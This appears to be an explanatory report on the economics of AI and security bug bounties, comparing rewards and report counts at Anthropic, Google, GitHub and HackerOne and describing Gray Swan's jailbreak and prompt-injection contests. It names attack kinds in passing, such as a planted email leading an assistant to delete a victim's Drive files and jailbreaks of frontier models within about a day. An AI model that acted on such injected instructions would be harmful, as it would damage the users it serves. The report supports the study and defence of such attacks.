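- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
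- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 overall, whatever its other scores. A serious jailbreak can therefore become trivial a few years later, once other tools have caught up. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon researchers' method would probably get a 0, but Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion. The scale lets a company value partial successes, which a bounty for universal jailbreaks alone would not reward.

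### The public security program

Anthropic opened its bounty for ordinary security flaws to everyone on May 7, 2026. Awards range from $100 to $10,000, depending on the flaw's severity and the product affected. The maximum is a tenth of OpenAI's base maximum of $100,000.

Anthropic treats features in beta or research preview as "non-core" for their first month, which puts them in a less important product category. OpenAI does nearly the opposite and pays a premium for reports on new features. Anthropic may expect to find many early flaws itself. It also sets a discretionary $100 bounty for a report that leads only to a documentation change, or for a flaw that another company fixes with Anthropic's coordination.

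The program's HackerOne page listed $550,835 in total payments. In the previous 90 days, Anthropic had received 429 reports and paid $199,450, about 36% of the all-time total. The figures don't show why so much was paid in that period. They also exclude the work of Anthropic's own models on other organizations' software, which Anthropic says had led to 5,087 reports to the software's maintainers by November 2, 2026.

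Dividing $199,450 by 429 gives about $465 per report received. This is not the average award, because many reports earn nothing. If one report in three earned money, the average award would be about $1,395. Some payments may also have been for reports that arrived before the 90 days began.

The $465 figure is an average over all reports, whereas OpenAI's average award of $590.95 in early 2026 covers only reports that earned money. Anthropic's average award would be higher than OpenAI's if fewer than about 79% of its reports earned anything, which seems very likely given how many reports companies usually reject. Anthropic also paid more in those 90 days than the roughly $123,000 a year that OpenAI's average implies. Anthropic was therefore probably paying researchers more at the time, although OpenAI's maximum reward was far larger.

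The program's published severity shares are 12.15% low, 43.32% medium, 43.72% high and 0.81% critical. The smallest number of reports that would produce these percentages is 247, with 30 low, 107 medium, 108 high and two critical. The next smallest is 494, which would include four critical reports.

Anthropic does not state which reports the percentages count. The average award was about $807 if they cover 247 reports that earned money in the same 90 days, or about $2,230 if they cover 247 reports that earned money over the program's whole life.

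## Google's AI program and report counts across the industry

Each year, Google publishes how much its bounty programs paid and, for some programs, how many reports they received. Its figures for AI flaws are hard to reconcile with one another, and AI accounts for only a small part of what it pays researchers.

### Rewards from 2023 to 2025

On October 26, 2023, Google (2023) listed the AI flaws it would pay for under its existing bounties. They included prompt injections that change a victim's account without the victim noticing, attacks that extract sensitive training data, and theft of a confidential model's exact weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Google excluded jailbreaks, as well as harmful uses of an AI product that other tools already made possible. Similarly, jailbreaks that only enable what other tools already make possible score 0 on Anthropic's 2026 draft scale.

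The announcement gave no maximum reward. Google covered AI flaws under its abuse program, which pays for reports of ways to misuse a product's features, such as getting large numbers of fake reviews onto Google Maps. By March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* set rewards of $100 to $13,337, depending on an attack's impact and probability. Only an attack that reviewers rated high on both could earn the maximum. A high-impact, low-probability attack earned $1,337, and one rated low on both received public credit but no money.

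Google opened a separate bounty program for AI flaws in October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, 2025). The maximum base reward is $20,000, 50% more than the abuse program's maximum. It applies to attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as Search, Gmail or the Gemini app. SecurityWeek reported a maximum of $15,000 for the same attack on a standard product, such as Google's coding agent Jules, and for leaks of sensitive data from flagship or standard products. Flaws in Google's other AI features earn up to $10,000. The program also covers theft of a model's parameters, lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment, unauthorized use of server features, lasting denial of service, and phishing attacks that insert code into Google's own pages.

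Suppose a researcher finds that a planted email can make Google's assistant delete files from the recipient's Google Drive. The base reward is up to $20,000 because Drive is a flagship product and the attack changes the victim's data. Under its general rules from early 2025, Google multiplied rewards by 1.5 for an exceptional report, 1 for a good one and 0.5 for a poor one. An exceptional report must explain the flaw's root cause and propose a patch or an effective mitigation. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the AI program uses the same multipliers as Google's other programs, so with the full base reward, the Drive flaw could earn $30,000, $20,000 or $10,000.

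Google's general program offers up to $151,515 with the same multiplier, about five times the AI program's maximum. The top reward is for an attack that runs code on a server handling Google account logins.

### Totals that don't add up

In the first year of its AI bounties, Google received over 150 reports and paid over $55,000, or about $370 per report (Google, 2025). One report in six led to what Google called key improvements. If Google paid only for those, the average award was about $2,200.

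Google also held a live hacking event on language models, where researchers submitted 35 reports and earned more than $87,000, an average of nearly $2,500 per report.

Kotsovinos and Flynn reported that Google had paid over $430,000 for AI-related issues by October 2025. But according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, an AI event in Tokyo that April led to over $400,000 in rewards. If the total includes Tokyo, only about $30,000 remains for all other AI awards over two years, which is less than the $55,000 Google had already announced. The first year's awards, the earlier live event and Tokyo add up to $542,000, about $112,000 more than the reported total.

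The October total may have left out some of the money paid at live events. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that Google defines an AI-related issue as one where interaction with a generative AI system is an integral part of the flaw. Researchers in Tokyo could have been paid for ordinary web flaws in the Gemini app that didn't meet that definition. This seems the most likely explanation, but it is a guess.

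Google's longer review of 2025 added another figure, $890,000, which news outlets interpreted in three ways:

- TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* put the new program's payments at $350,000, "bringing the total AI-related payouts to $890,000", which sounds like an all-time total.
- heise online's *Google*, a German account, put the new program's payments at $390,000 and treated the $890,000 as the total for AI flaws in 2025 alone.
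- SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* credited the whole $890,000 to the new program.

TechRadar's version fits the earlier figures. Subtracting $350,000 from $890,000 leaves $540,000 for the time before the new program, close to the $542,000 from the first year and the two events. The match may be a coincidence, because it leaves no money for any other AI reports between early 2025 and October. It also doesn't explain the $430,000.

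If the $890,000 covers only 2025, the all-time total including earlier awards is about $1.03 million. Google had therefore probably paid between $0.9 million and slightly over $1 million for AI flaws by the end of 2025. It paid $17.1 million across all its programs that year, at most about 5% of it for AI flaws. It paid over $3.7 million for Chrome flaws and over $3.5 million for cloud flaws.

Google paid researchers $11.8 million across all its programs in 2024. The total rose by about 45% in 2025, while the number of researchers paid rose by only 13%, from 660 to 747. Average earnings per researcher rose from about $17,900 to $22,900.

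### Averages from the 2025 live events

Google held four invitation-only hacking events in 2025, which together accounted for about 17% of the year's payments.

| Event | Reports | Total paid | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, April (AI) | over 70 | over $400,000 | about $5,700 |
| Sunnyvale, June (cloud) | 130 | $1,600,000 | about $12,300 |
| Las Vegas, August | 77 | $380,000 | about $4,900 |
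| Mexico City, October (AI, Android, cloud and others) | 107 | $566,000 | about $5,300 |

The average payment per report in Tokyo was about 15 times the average from the first year of AI bounties. Google chose who came to Tokyo, while the 150 earlier reports could come from anyone, including people whose reports were worthless. The higher average therefore doesn't necessarily mean that flaws in Google's AI products had become 15 times as serious.

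These averages per report may be lower than the average award. Google wrote that researchers "filed" the Tokyo reports, whereas heise online called them valid. If some earned nothing, the average award was higher than $5,700. Totals can also grow after an event ends. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $458,000 at Live Hacking Event* gave an earlier total for Mexico City, or about $4,300 per report. Google's later total for the same 107 reports was about $1,000 higher per report.

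The Sunnyvale event shows how much a few invited experts can affect a program's yearly average. Google's cloud program processed 1,774 reports in 2025 and paid an average of roughly $2,000 per report. If its totals include Sunnyvale, the event accounted for 7% of the reports and about 45% of the money, and the other reports averaged about $1,200 each. That is close to the average of about $1,250 in the program's first months in 2024, when Google triaged over 400 reports, identified over 200 distinct vulnerabilities and paid over $500,000.

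Researchers submitted 192 reports on open-source software to Google in 2025, according to the company's figures, and 62 of them earned a total of about $327,000. The average was about $1,700 per report and $5,300 per award.

### Growth rates without counts

HackerOne says that researchers earned $81 million through its platform, which many companies use, in the year to June 2025, and that reports of AI flaws rose by over 200%, with reports of prompt injection up 540%.

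These percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying counts. A 540% rise could be from 5 reports to 32 or from 500 to 3,200. The total can also rise because more companies accept AI reports. If three times as many companies accepted them and the average per company stayed the same, the total would rise by 200% even though no product had become less secure.

Companies also disagree about which prompt injections are flaws. The code-hosting company GitHub holds users responsible for injections in content they chose to give an AI tool. OpenAI's safety bounty might pay for the same attack if it reliably made the user's agent do something harmful.

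### How AI-written reports inflate the numbers

With AI tools, writing a plausible report takes very little effort, but a company's engineers still have to check it. Someone who submits 100 unchecked reports, each with a 2% chance of being valid, has an 87% chance of at least one valid report (1 − 0.98^100), while the company can expect to review 98 bad reports to find two good ones. If many people do this, the total number of reports will rise sharply, and much more than the number of valid ones.

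GitHub said in 2026 that it was receiving a growing number of legitimate reports, but also many that lacked a working proof of concept or covered issues its rules already excluded. It did not object to researchers using AI, as long as they checked the results before submitting them.

In July, GitHub (2026) announced fixed rewards for the public and higher ones for an invitation-only group of proven researchers, which it calls VIPs.

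| Severity | Public reward | VIP reward | Findings needed to qualify as a VIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

GitHub cut public rewards by at least half at every level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical flaw previously earned $20,000 to over $30,000.

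GitHub also limited researchers without a good enough track record to four initial submissions. Someone whose reports are valid 2% of the time has about an 8% chance of submitting at least one valid report in four tries, while a careful newcomer who is right half the time has a 94% chance. The limit should discourage mass submissions without shutting out many capable people.

The lower public rewards may matter less than the limit. Sridhar and Ng, like Wang and colleagues, found that the elasticity of reports with respect to rewards was about 0.2, which means that halving rewards would reduce reports by only about 13%. But Wang and colleagues also found that reports of the most serious flaws responded far more strongly to money, which is a good reason to keep high rewards for researchers who have already found such flaws.

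GitHub's report count could now fall sharply even if its products have as many flaws as before. The number of paid reports could also fall, because GitHub now gives merchandise instead of money for minor findings that lead to a fix but pose no significant security risk. GitHub did not disclose in either of its announcements how many reports it had been receiving.

Google made deeper cuts in 2026, when it reduced its Chrome rewards. According to SecurityWeek, researchers complained that some were a tenth of their former size. Google still expected to pay more in total that year than in 2025.

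By early October, Google had temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source program, which had received 192 reports in 2025. The cause was a surge of invalid AI-generated reports that overwhelmed reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) and *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). Google had warned in March about reports of minor issues and of bugs that AI tools had made up, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in widely used open-source software, had also paused new submissions, SecurityWeek reported.

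### Anthropic's backlog of flaws in open-source software

While these programs were turning reports away, Anthropic was using its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws. It pays no bounties for this work. By November 2, 2026, the results were as follows:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
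| Candidates the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports the maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws patched | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, so reports that start with an AI model can be mostly valid. The rate may be lower for the 31,590 unreviewed candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to critical and high-severity flaws. But even if only half of them are real, there are nearly 16,000 more flaws. The confirmed flaws include some that other people had already reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so not all of them would earn a bounty.

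Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of these had been reported to maintainers. Anthropic blamed limited capacity for the backlog of about 4,100 that it and the firms had not yet reported. Anthropic also sent maintainers 3,225 reports without the firms' review and warned that these might include false positives.

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported. That share will probably grow, because patches take time, but each new report adds to the maintainers' work. The models are finding flaws faster than people can check and fix them, so the number of reports or patches depends much more on how many reviewers and maintainers are available than on how many flaws exist.

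### Contests that record failed attempts

A company that receives 20 valid reports through a bounty can't tell whether researchers made 200 attempts (a 10% success rate) or 200,000 (0.01%). Gray Swan can count attempts because contestants attack AI models on its own platform.

Its $300,000 contest in October 2026 rewarded prompt injections against AI agents. According to Kahn, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI company Reflection AI sponsored the prizes, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until November 2. The agents work in simulated environments, so contestants can try attacks that would be dangerous on a live product.

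A contest can also show how long models resist attack. In Gray Swan's first contest, held in September 2024, contestants jailbroke some open models from Chinese companies within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to jailbreak, but skilled contestants could usually do it within about a day.

Success rates still depend on who takes part and how they work. Contestants can use their own AI agents if a person directs each one, and an agent can make many more attempts than a person typing by hand. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models had become much more robust since 2024 and that fewer people now had the skills to attack them. Both changes would lower the success rate. Gray Swan uses its Discord channel to measure the contest community's membership, which is about 15,000. That number hasn't fallen, but it wouldn't show a loss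 of skilled attackers.
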